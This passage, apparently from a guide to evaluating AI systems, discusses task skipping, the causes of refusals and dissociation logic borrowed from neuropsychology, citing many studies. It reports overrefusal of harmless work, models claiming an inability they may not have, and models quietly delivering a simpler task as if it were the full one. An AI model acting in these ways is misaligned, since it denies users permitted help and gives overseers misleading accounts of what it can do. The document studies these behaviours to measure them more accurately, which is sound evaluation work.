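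Content also affected choices. Wang and colleagues found that models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Between two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. Models also tended to choose explaining concepts over recommending products, and technical work over real estate. Several models often chose based on which option came first, and the researchers corrected for this.

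These experiments measured which tasks models chose but not how well they did them. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models also do better at the tasks they choose. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out tasks one at a time. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. Motivation ratings given before a task also correlated at 0.33 with another model's assessment of the finished work.

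Performance therefore tended to be better on chosen tasks, but the link is weak and indirect. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in performance. The researchers stopped each choice session before the model did the task, so they did not directly compare its work on chosen and rejected tasks. They also included tasks that no language model could complete, such as counting from one to a billion, which may have strengthened the correlation.

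The ratings mixed reluctance with inability. When models explained low scores, some called the task "tedious" or "repetitive", and others said they could not do it. When Nahum and colleagues asked about the components of motivation separately, overall motivation was more closely tied to interest, challenge and value than to mastery and fear. Models strongly avoided a task after being told that it was probably too difficult for them and that their effort would make no difference, although their ability had not changed. The same message made their work worse when they did attempt the task, so an evaluator should keep discouraging language out of forced attempts.

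A model that consistently favours one option may still work about equally well on the other. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, told five models that right answers to reading questions would earn donations for a named recipient. Two models did better when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers also found no effect on longer tasks, though that test was too small to detect a slight one. These preferences concerned who would benefit, so the results may not apply to tedious work.

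### How much a skip shifts the estimate

A skip is evidence of weakness to the extent that the system is more likely to skip tasks it would fail than tasks it would solve. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a system's ability is 2 or 4 on the scale used for fitting profiles. With a slope of 1, the system would solve a level-3 task 27% of the time if its ability is 2 and 73% of the time if it is 4. A failed attempt therefore favours the lower ability by 2.7 to 1. The table shows how much one skip would favour the lower ability under three patterns of skipping.

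| Pattern of skipping | Skips, of tasks it would solve | Skips, of tasks it would fail | Odds favouring the lower ability | Skips that equal one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented system with a d′ of 1.53 | 10% | 60% | 2.0 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Highest correlation found by Ackerman | 35% | 65% | 1.3 to 1 | 3.6 |
| Median gap found by Saxena and Upadhyay | 25% | 31% | 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

The second row assumes that the system would solve half the questions and delegates half of them, so a correlation of 0.3 means a gap of 30 points. The third row combines the measured gap of 5.6 points with an assumed delegation rate of 25% on tasks the system would solve. If the system instead delegated 1.4% of the tasks it would solve and 7% of those it would fail, the gap would be the same, but each delegation would be much stronger evidence that the system would fail the task.

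Caution has a similar effect. When the system in the earlier table is very cautious, it skips 94% of the tasks it would fail and 50% of those it would solve, a ratio of about 2 to 1. When it has very little caution, it skips 30% and 2%, a ratio of 15 to 1. A skip by a system that attempts almost everything is therefore stronger evidence that it would fail the task than a skip by a cautious system.

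Adding up many weak skips works only if they have separate causes. If a system skips 50 sorting tasks because sorting is tedious, the fiftieth skip says no more about its ability than the first. An evaluator therefore needs to check for other explanations before she counts skips as evidence of weakness:

- **Tedium.** She can offer a few items of the same kind in place of a long list. If the system converts five temperatures correctly but skips a list of 100, it can do the conversion, although it might still make mistakes over a long list.
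- **Length.** She can compare the skipped task with a more varied one that needs an equally long answer. If the system skips both, length may be the reason.
- **Surface cues.** She can make an easy problem look hard, for instance by adding symbols or unfamiliar names, and see whether the system starts to skip it.
- **Reluctance to delegate.** She can offer a helper that is always right. If the system still answers questions it usually gets wrong, its failure to skip other tasks is not evidence that it can do them.

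## What refusals reveal

A system that declines a task often gives a reason, but the evaluator can't assume it is the real one. Suppose she shows a model a photo of a medicine label and asks how many tablets an adult should take, and it replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The model may be unable to read the small print, or unsure whether a digit is a 1 or a 7. Its developer may have trained it not to give doses. The photo may cut off the line with the dose, so that nobody could answer. Or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model.

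Only an inability to read the print is a weakness in the ability she is testing, though a refusal due to uncertainty is some evidence of that weakness. A model that refuses because it noticed the missing line has probably read the rest of the label well. A refusal caused by training or a filter is almost no evidence of how well the model reads. She can look for the cause of a refusal by changing one thing at a time.

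| Source of the refusal | Change that should end it |
|---|---|
| The system cannot do the task | Make the task easier, for example with larger print |
| The system is uncertain | Tell it that a best guess is acceptable |
| The developer trained it to decline | Ask for something harmless that takes the same skill, such as the number of tablets in the box |
| The request is flawed | Supply the missing part |
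| A filter blocks the request | Run the same model without the filter |

A refusal can have several causes at once. If the print in a photo is blurred and the developer has also trained the model not to give doses, a sharper photo alone will not produce an answer.

### The stated reason

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals by the reason stated. The models called the request wrong or harmful in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to comply in 1%. Claims of inability may be more common when the request is harmless.

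The reasons given for refusing depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Both received the same requests, so much of the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to phrase a refusal. A model can also cite ethics when refusing a task it is unable to do. For example, a model that declines to write a computer virus because viruses do harm might be unable to write one that works.

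The reason stated in a response is easy to identify, and two people who separately labelled 100 of the responses agreed on every one. It is harder to tell whether that reason explains the refusal. Some responses even contained a refusal followed by the requested work, so Li and colleagues judged compliance by the work delivered.

Refusals with different causes can also look alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or unsupported, another is unsafe because it concerns a real and sensitive target, and the other two are similar questions that a model should answer. The two kinds of refusal had much in common inside the six small models tested, and the signals that distinguish them emerged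 mainly in the later stages of processing. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model first commits to refusing and only then settles on a reason.

### Knowing when to refuse and knowing why

A model can also misidentify what is wrong with a request. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on questions to be answered from a supplied text. They started with questions that leading models had answered correctly and introduced six kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction, an ambiguity or a missing fact. Slight flaws left the question answerable, but when a serious flaw made it unanswerable, the model had to refuse and pick the right reason from a list.

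GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions and identified the right reason for refusing only 54.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 47.4%.

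Models overused "I don't have enough information" as a reason, which makes it a poor guide to what went wrong. On the single-passage questions, a quarter of all responses said that information was missing, often when the actual flaw was an ambiguity or a mismatch in the level of detail (for example, the question asks for a city's average income but the text gives two people's salaries).

GPT-4o's refusals were also weak evidence that a question was unanswerable. It refused about 96% of the unanswerable questions and at least 60% of the answerable ones, so it was at most 1.6 times as likely to refuse an unanswerable question as an answerable one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 extra tokens to think raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point, though newer models may do better. Like AbstentionBench, this test covers flawed questions, not tasks beyond a model's ability.

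### Refusals that depend on a persona

Refusals can change even when the task stays the same. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The prompts told the model to answer as one of 15 personas, such as a Black person, a Christian or an able-bodied person. On average, the models refused 1.37% of the logic questions, 5.64% of the politeness ratings and 14.68% of the offensiveness ratings.

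With a persona, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.27% of requests to rate how offensive a text was. Without one, it refused none. Playing a character might make its ratings worse, but could hardly leave it unable to give one. Across models and tasks, the refusal rate also varied by persona, from 4.24% for an able-bodied person to 14.67% for a Black person. Some refusals sounded like inability, such as when a model said it could not classify the text without more context.

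The model and the task made more difference than the persona, however, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness ratings, while the newer and much smaller Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. A change in how Meta trained its models to refuse is a more likely explanation than the smaller model being that much better at judging offensiveness.

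### Blocks outside the model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a safety index in December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface through which other software sends the model requests. The company tested proprietary models through their developers' APIs and ran open-weight models locally without any safety filter. Refusals in the open-weight tests must therefore come from the model, while those in the proprietary tests may come from the model or the software around it.

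In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, the interface returned an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. They left these cases out of their analysis of refusal wording.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design in *RefusalBench*, a different test from the 2025 one of the same name. Anthropic's four Claude models refused 2,223 times, and 99.8% of those refusals cited safety policy, apparently in a few standard wordings. The researchers therefore treated the results as describing Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not the models alone. The results reveal very little about how well Claude designs proteins.

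### "Learned incapacity"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that claimed it could not do something it seemed able to do. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the Korean market for AI recruitment start-ups in detail, weighing regulation, competitors and barriers to entry. When Lee asked it to judge its own provider, it replied that it had no access to internal documents and no basis for a judgement. Yet it had assessed other companies without seeing their internal documents, and it agreed that an outsider would find this inconsistent.

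Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which an animal that could not escape something unpleasant stops trying even when escape becomes possible. The idea is that training has penalised answers on certain subjects until the model responds that it cannot give them.

Lee considers three simpler explanations. A filter might react to the provider's name, but reworded questions that avoided obvious triggers got similar refusals. The model might lack the information, but that had not stopped it from speculating about other companies. Or its developer might have made it cautious for legal reasons, which Lee accepts fits the pattern.

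The second explanation is stronger than Lee allows, because the tasks were not well matched. Judging whether a start-up could survive in Korea takes public facts and some reasoning. Several questions about the provider concerned its hidden rules, or whether it had trained the model to steer customers towards a more expensive product. A model cannot learn these things by inspecting itself, so "I have no basis for judging" may have been a fair answer.

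The model's admissions are also weak evidence, because Lee deliberately pressed it on its contradictions, and a model under such pressure may agree with whatever the user proposes. Lee chose the material partly because it contained selective refusals, so their frequency there doesn't indicate how common they are elsewhere. The sensitive questions came mostly later in the conversation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the subject from that of a long argument. Lee presents the study as a source of hypotheses and makes no claim about causes. The study shows that a model can say "I can't" on one subject while doing loosely similar work on another, but not that it could have done the work it declined.

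A better test would give the model the same kind of public documents about its provider and about a rival, ask the same questions about both, and start a new conversation each time.

### Crossing difficulty with sensitivity

An evaluator can test whether a system refuses tasks because of inability or because of a policy by varying difficulty and sensitivity independently. Suppose she prepares 400 programs of similar length, each with one bug. In half of them the bug makes a calendar crash, and in the other half it lets a stranger read someone's calendar. Half of each kind are easy because the bug is in a single line, and half are hard because it arises from how several functions interact. This gives her four groups of 100 tasks. The table shows invented refusal rates for five systems.

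| System | Easy, harmless | Hard, harmless | Easy, sensitive | Hard, sensitive | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% | Ability |
| B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | Policy |
| C | 0% | 40% | 50% | 70% | Both, acting independently |
| D | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% | An interaction |
| E | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | Policy, which may hide inability |

System A refuses more often as tasks get harder, whatever the subject, which suggests that it refuses tasks it cannot do. This is not proof, because a cautious system may decline hard tasks that it could do, so the evaluator should follow up by making System A attempt the hard tasks that are harmless. System B refuses sensitive tasks at the same rate whether they are easy or hard, which suggests that its refusals come from a policy.

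For system C, it might seem that the rate on hard sensitive tasks should be 40% plus 50%, or 90%. But some tasks would trigger both causes, and the system can only refuse them once. If the causes are independent, the expected rate is

1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The same calculation for system D gives 19%, far below the 80% observed. Difficulty and sensitivity together have an effect that neither has alone, for at least three possible reasons. The developer may allow elementary security questions and forbid advanced ones. The system may be worse at security than at ordinary debugging, perhaps because the developer removed security material from its training data. Or it may have learned to use safety refusals to avoid sensitive tasks it would probably fail.

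The evaluator can have system D attempt the hard sensitive tasks, for example by using a version that the developer has not trained to refuse them. If it solves most of them, policy was the cause. If it fails them much more often than the hard harmless ones, it is weaker in that subject. If it fails both kinds often and at about the same rate, the third explanation becomes more plausible, because the weakness is general and only the refusals depend on the subject.

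System E refuses every sensitive task, so its refusal rate does not vary with difficulty. The evaluator can only estimate its ability on these tasks from its performance on harmless ones, assuming that the skill carries over.

The design depends on matching the tasks for difficulty. If the security bugs are harder to find than the crashes, a difference in ability will look like a difference in policy. She can check the match by giving all the tasks to people, or to a system that attempts everything. She also needs enough tasks, because with 100 in a group, a refusal rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

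Weidener and colleagues carried out the sensitivity half of this design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asked for the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, on a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and on a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 20.0% for the harmless proteins, 33.6% for the pathogen proteins, and 41.8% for the third group, though individual models differed widely.

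| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Most sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Grok's refusals rose steeply while the kind of task stayed the same, which suggests a policy. Kimi refused nearly everything, so its refusals could reflect either a policy of refusing the whole field or an inability to do the work. Much older models attempted almost all of the same prompts, which makes inability less likely, but the study did not check whether their answers were correct.

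Comparing the two Claude models also supports a policy explanation. Opus 4.7 mostly refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.5 had mostly answered, 21 of them about harmless proteins, and no prompts changed in the other direction. A newer model is unlikely to have become unable to do so many tasks that its predecessor could do.

Differences in refusal rates between types of task are harder to interpret. On harmless proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think the models refuse more often when someone could use the output more directly. But designing an enzyme may also be harder than predicting a structure, and the study did not vary difficulty separately.

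An evaluator can also keep the task fixed and vary the refusal policy. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that pairs an image with a harmless question and changes only the instruction about when to refuse. One instruction is to refuse if the image does not contain enough evidence, and another is to refuse only harmful requests. Because the questions are harmless, any safety refusal under the second instruction shows that the model is applying the policy to questions it should not cover.

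### Easier tasks in place of the one requested

A system may avoid a task without saying "no", by doing only part of it or doing a different one. A model asked to prove that a formula holds for every whole number might only check it for the numbers 1 to 10. A model asked for a program that schedules staff across several sites might write one that handles a single site. A count of refusals will not include these substitutions.

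Li and colleagues found that models gave only part of what the user asked for in 4% of responses. In 39% of refusals, the model supplied something else of substance, such as general information or a safer piece of writing. Some developers train models to do this with harmful requests, so that the user still gets some help.

Partial answers can far outnumber refusals. On the most sensitive protein prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined outright 6.4% of the time and did the whole task 16.2% of the time. It left out something substantial in 64.3% of its responses, and in another 10.6% it deflected or addressed a changed or narrower task. Weidener and colleagues found nine models that refused fewer than half of these prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. Only 32.4% of those partial answers came with a safety-related reason. The rest may reflect gaps in ability, but they may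 also reflect ordinary caution or incomplete work.

A system that substitutes easier tasks for the ones requested can badly distort its capability profile. Suppose it receives 100 tasks at demand level 4. It completes 30 as requested, refuses 10, and delivers a correct level-2 version of the other 60. Someone who counts only refusals will conclude that it avoided 10% of the tasks. A grader who checks only whether the work is correct will record 90 successes at level 4 instead of 30. A careful grader can correct the record if the system says that it simplified the task, but if it presents the simpler version as the full job, the result is as misleading as concealment.

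To catch a system that simplifies a task instead of refusing it, the evaluator should write down what a complete answer must contain before she runs the test, then record whether the system did the requested task, part of it, or a different one. She can rate how demanding the completed task was and count it as a success only at that level. She can use these records in place of refusals in the crossed design. If the system simplifies harmless tasks more often as they get harder, the likely cause is limited ability. If it simplifies sensitive tasks more often than harmless ones of the same difficulty, the likely cause is policy.

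## What uneven scores show about separate abilities

Suppose an evaluator has accounted for a system's skips and refusals and has two scores she trusts. The system correctly names 95% of the objects in a set of photographs, but picks the longer of two lines only 60% of the time. The gap could mean that these are separate abilities and that she cannot predict one from the other, or it could mean only that the line test is harder. Neuropsychologists face the same question when they infer how the mind is organised from what people can and can't do after a brain injury.

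### Single and double dissociations

After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits in order, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This is a dissociation, a pattern in which one ability is impaired and another is spared or much less impaired. It fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that memories pass through short-term memory to reach long-term storage. If so, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and more, and HM had lost something that only long-term memory needs.

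Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that when Elizabeth Warrington described KF to Tim Shallice, Shallice replied that this was "theoretically impossible". HM and KF form a double dissociation, a pair of cases with opposite patterns. KF's case led psychologists towards theories in which memories can reach long-term storage without going through the short-term store for spoken material.

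Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the idea in 1955, wanted a double dissociation because a single one may only show that one task is more vulnerable to damage. Patients with temporal lobe damage can be bad at telling things apart by sight but still good at doing so by touch. Teuber pointed out that such damage might affect both abilities and merely disrupt the visual one more easily. That explanation no longer works if another patient with damage elsewhere shows the reverse pattern. Similarly, a model that can add three-digit numbers but not six-digit ones does not have two separate abilities, because the longer sums require more of the same skill.

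If two abilities fail together, that is also weak evidence that they are a single ability. One injury can damage two neighbouring parts of the brain, and a developer can leave two unrelated subjects out of the training data.

### Testing whether a gap is real

Scores vary by chance, so before interpreting a dissociation the evaluator has to check that there is one. She can compare the system with a group of controls, using a formula that Crawford and Howell published in 1998 for comparing one patient with a small group of healthy people:

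t = (x − M) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the system's score, n is the number of controls, and M and s are the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Suppose ten controls average 80 on a test, with a standard deviation of 5, and the system scores 65. Then t is −2.86. If the system belonged to the same population as the controls, it would score at least this far from the mean about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). An ordinary z-score divides the 15-point gap by 5 to get −3, which gives a p of 0.003. That p is too small because it treats a mean and standard deviation estimated from ten models as exact.

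Running this check on each test separately isn't enough, because nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. With these ten controls, a score below about 68.1 counts as impaired at the usual 5% level. If the controls have the same mean and standard deviation on a second test, a system that scores 68 on the first test and 69 on the second counts as impaired only on the first.

Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients whose deficits on two tasks were exactly equal. In the worst case, the conventional criteria wrongly classified 55.1% of them as having a dissociation. A rate this high is not surprising, because if a patient's true level is right at the cut-off on both tasks and chance affects the two scores independently, the two scores will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off half the time.

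The remedy is to test the difference itself, by calculating the gap between the two scores for each control and applying the same formula to the gaps. If the tests use different scales, the evaluator needs a more elaborate formula that standardises the scores first. The more closely the tests correlate among the controls, the smaller the difference needed for significance. If both tests have a standard deviation of 5, the system's gap must differ from the controls' average gap by about 17 points to be significant at the 5% level when the tests are uncorrelated, but by just over 5 points when the correlation is 0.9.

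In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) explain the role of correlation with a police search for someone "very unusual". Charlie has extreme scores on two traits, while Fred is a little above average on one and a little below on the other. If the traits are unrelated, Charlie is the better suspect. But if they correlate at 0.9, people who are high on one are nearly always high on the other, so Charlie's scores fit the pattern and Fred's are more unusual. In two large samples of patients, Bates and colleagues found that researchers who ignore the correlation could miss many dissociations, especially between closely correlated tests.

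*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a dissociation logically requires only an unusual difference between a patient's scores on two tasks. Real dissociations are easier to detect if the patient doesn't also have to be impaired on one or both tasks. This helps when the evaluator has few controls, because the test then has little statistical power and will often miss a real gap.

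### Choosing the comparison models

The formula assumes that the controls are independent, which is roughly true of ten people picked from a town but may not be true of ten language models. Several may be versions of one base model, others may have trained on a stronger model's answers, and nearly all will have trained on much of the same web text.

In the extreme case, the ten controls are two models with five near-identical copies of each. The mean is still 80 and the standard deviation across the ten is still 5, but the evaluator has only two independent scores. If she redoes the calculation with n = 2, the p-value for a score of 65 rises from about 0.02 to about 0.3, and the apparent weakness is no longer statistically significant. Real controls fall between this case and ten fully independent models. She can reduce the problem by using one model from each family, though models from different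 families may still share training data.

The choice of controls also determines what counts as a weakness. If every current model is bad at comparing line lengths, a model with this problem will seem normal compared with other models but severely deficient compared with people. Someone choosing between models needs to know how they compare with each other, but deciding whether a model can take over a person's job requires a comparison with people.

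Neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy minds have the same basic organisation, which lets them combine the evidence from HM and KF as two different injuries to a single design. Two versions of one base model may share a design, but models from different developers may never have shared one. If one developer's model is good at law and bad at chemistry, and another's is the reverse, the evaluator learns that a model can have either ability without the other. But this doesn't show that either model has separate parts for law and chemistry, because the developers may just have chosen different training data.

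### Why the scores have to cross

Two patients can show opposite patterns even if they differ only in how much of one shared capacity, such as attention, they have lost. Bates and colleagues describe one patient who has 75% of the capacity left and another who has 30%. On task A, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On task B, performance hardly changes until almost a third of the capacity is gone, then falls steeply. The table gives plausible scores.

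| Capacity left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 98% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% |

The less impaired patient does better on B than on A, and the more impaired patient does the reverse. A single capacity explains this pattern, even though it looks like a double dissociation. The same pattern could appear in a large and a small version of one AI model.

However, the less impaired patient does better than the other on both tasks. In a crossed double dissociation, each case beats the other on one task. HM and KF crossed in this way, since HM was better at repeating digits and KF was better at learning word pairs. One shared capacity cannot produce a crossing, provided that more of it never lowers either score:

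1. Suppose that both scores depend on a single process, and that a system with more of it never does worse on either task.
2. System 1 beats System 2 on task A. If System 1 had the same amount of the process or less, it could not have scored higher, so it must have more.
3. System 2 beats System 1 on task B. By the same reasoning, System 2 must have more.
4. Each system cannot have more than the other, so the supposition is false.

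*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives essentially this proof for different measures of what people consciously see. The proof holds regardless of how hard the tasks are or what shape the curves have, but the evaluator has to show that both differences between the systems are larger than chance would produce.

The proof fails if strengthening the process can lower one of the scores. For example, a more cautious model correctly declines more unanswerable questions but also wrongly declines more answerable ones. If two models differ only in caution, the more cautious one will therefore score higher on unanswerable questions and lower on answerable ones. An evaluator who applied the proof here would wrongly conclude that the models differ in more than one way.

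### Reversed association

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association, which also covers cases like caution. Both scores rise between one pair of systems, but between another pair one score rises while the other falls. Three systems are enough to show this pattern, as in this invented example.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
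|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 50% |
| Y | 60% | 70% |
| Z | 80% | 55% |

From X to Y, both scores rise. A general ability that raises both scores could explain this, but caution alone cannot. From Y to Z, the first score rises and the second falls, which a difference in caution could explain but the general ability could not. If each score always rose or always fell with a single process, a graph of one score against the other would slope only up or only down, but this one slopes up from X to Y and down from Y to Z.

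In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij work out which assumptions this argument needs. A reversed association rules out a single process only if each score moves in one direction as the process increases. If one score rises and then falls, a single process can produce the pattern. For example, a moderate amount of written reasoning might improve a model's answers to easy questions and a large amount might make them worse, while its answers to hard questions keep improving. Three versions of the model that differ only in how much they write could then show a reversed association.

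Kadlec and van Rooij also found an error in a stronger claim. Dunn and Kirsner had argued that a reversed association can only occur when the underlying processes are independent of one another. The counter-example has two processes, p and q, with q completely determined by p:

score A = p + q, where q = −p²

Suppose that score B depends on p alone. When p is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, score A is 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09. Both scores rise over the first step, but over the second, B rises while A falls. This is a reversed association, although the two processes are not independent. (The formula for q violates the paper's further condition that neither process is negative, but using 1 − p² instead fixes this without changing the pattern.) Something similar can happen when a model's output length is limited, because longer reasoning leaves less room for the answer.

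When scores move consistently in one direction, a reversed association shows that more than one process is at work, but not that the processes can vary separately. That stronger conclusion requires further assumptions. It is enough to assume that both scores rise with each process and that any link between the processes makes them rise together. Under those assumptions, an evaluator can reject a single process using an ordinary crossed double dissociation, without a reversed association.

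### Dissociations without separate systems

Two tasks may share almost all their processes even if they don't depend on exactly the same ones. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) describes two people with allergies. One can eat peanuts but not prawns, and the other the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet people digest both foods with the same system, and the difference lies in a few small chemical steps. Similarly, an AI model might fail every history question that asks for a date because of one fault in how it writes numbers, even though it has learned the history.

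One task can be impaired without the other even when both use all the same parts. In another of Chater's examples, one athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Both events use the whole hand, but they press hardest on different parts of it, so each athlete can still do the other event.

Chater also describes a double dissociation that arises only from back-up strategies. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can write while sitting on a chair but can't reach the fruit. The dissociation appears because each task has a substitute for a different one of the two. Such compensation can make a weakness in something both tasks normally use look like a weakness in only one task.

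These examples matter more to an evaluator who generalises to new tasks than to one who only wants to predict results on the same tasks. A person who is allergic to prawns should avoid them however digestion works. But an evaluator who concludes from the allergy that he lacks a whole system for digesting seafood will wrongly predict that he can't eat cod.

David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to an artificial network can impair one ability more than another even if the network has no separate module for each. His network learned to read words by way of their meanings, and it used all its connections for both concrete and abstract words. One set of connections produced a first estimate of a word's meaning, and another refined it. As Davies reports, removing 20% of the first set mainly harmed the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the second set harmed concrete words more. The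 network had learned more features for concrete words, which made their meanings easier to recover from a poor first estimate.

### Weighing the rival explanations

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules, but denies that neuropsychologists need it to. No other science deduces its theories from its data with certainty either. A double dissociation is ordinary evidence, and it supports whichever explanation makes it more probable. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

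odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there are two systems ÷ chance of it if there is one)

Davies takes an estimate of one of these chances from an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies could still handle regular verbs but not irregular ones, and only one copy had the reverse pattern. The chance that two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore

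2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

A single network can produce a double dissociation, but this one very rarely did. To complete the calculation, someone would have to do the same damage to a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. Suppose this network produced the pattern ten times as often. If other evidence had favoured a single route by 20 to 1, the dissociation would reduce those odds to 2 to 1, so a single route would still be more likely even though the dissociation was good evidence for two.

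How often each half of the pattern occurs also matters. In Plunkett and Bandelow's network, one kind of dissociation was 126 times as common as the other. They would expect damage to a two-route network to produce the two kinds more evenly. So if an evaluator finds dozens of models that are good at A and bad at B, but only one with the reverse pattern, she should be slow to conclude that the abilities are separate.

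She also has to allow for how she found the pair. The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two copies picked at random, but anyone who searched all 13,720 would certainly find a matching pair. With 50 tests there are 1,225 pairs, and at the 5% level about 61 of them would show an unusual gap by chance. An evaluator who notices a striking dissociation in a large table of results should therefore check it on new questions before relying on it.

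Chater is closer to this position than his examples suggest. He rejects double dissociation as a general rule for discovering modules, but he accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't explain it. The patient KF was such a case. The old theory implied that someone with a badly damaged short-term memory could not learn normally, but KF did, so one patient was enough to cast serious doubt on the theory.

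### Clinical vision tests on AI models

In a study published in 2025, two vision researchers applied neuropsychological methods to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three AI models that handle both images and text. They gave each model 51 visual tests between August and November 2024. Twenty-nine were clinical or research tests for detecting visual impairments, and 22 came from experimental psychology. In some tests, the model had to name a drawing. In others, it had to pick which of two or three pictures matched a target, decide whether two pictures were the same, or judge whether a statement about a picture was true.

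The researchers sent each question and its images in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They told the models to give a definite answer even when unsure, as clinicians often tell patients, and marked vague answers wrong. Most of the images could not have been in the models' training data because the researchers had generated them or scanned them from test booklets that were not online.

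For 24 tests, they used published scores from healthy adults. For the other 27, they recruited 60 people online. They counted a model as impaired on a test if it scored more than two standard deviations below the human average, a common clinical threshold. Of the 50 tests where this could be calculated, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18, and Gemini was impaired on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would fall below the threshold on about one test in 50 by chance.

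The models did as well as or better than people at naming ordinary drawings and silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing the lengths, sizes or angles of simple shapes and at recognising shapes that were partly hidden. For instance, they could name letters and shapes shown separately but made many more mistakes when the same ones overlapped.

The researchers also tested whether the gap between simple judgements and object recognition could be due to chance. They repeatedly shuffled the labels that marked each test as simple or advanced, and the shuffled labels rarely produced a gap as large as the real one (p = 0.003). This guards against treating a small difference, such as 68 versus 69, as meaningful, but only for groups of tests, not individual pairs.

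The three models had similar profiles, with correlations above 0.79 across the tests, so they do not form a double dissociation with one another and count as fewer than three independent cases. People with some forms of visual agnosia have roughly the reverse pattern. They can match or copy a drawing but can't recognise what it shows. Pairing such a patient with GPT-4o would nominally complete a double dissociation, but the two do not share a design.

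Even so, the single dissociation is informative for the same reason that KF's was. These models recognised objects very well but couldn't report simple facts about lines, so an evaluator can't infer the simpler skill from the more advanced one, even though recognising objects seems to require judging lines and edges well. Teuber's worry applies less here than usual, because the models failed tests that people find easy. But a test that is easy for people may be hard for any model trained on captioned images, since captions seldom describe the angle of a line.

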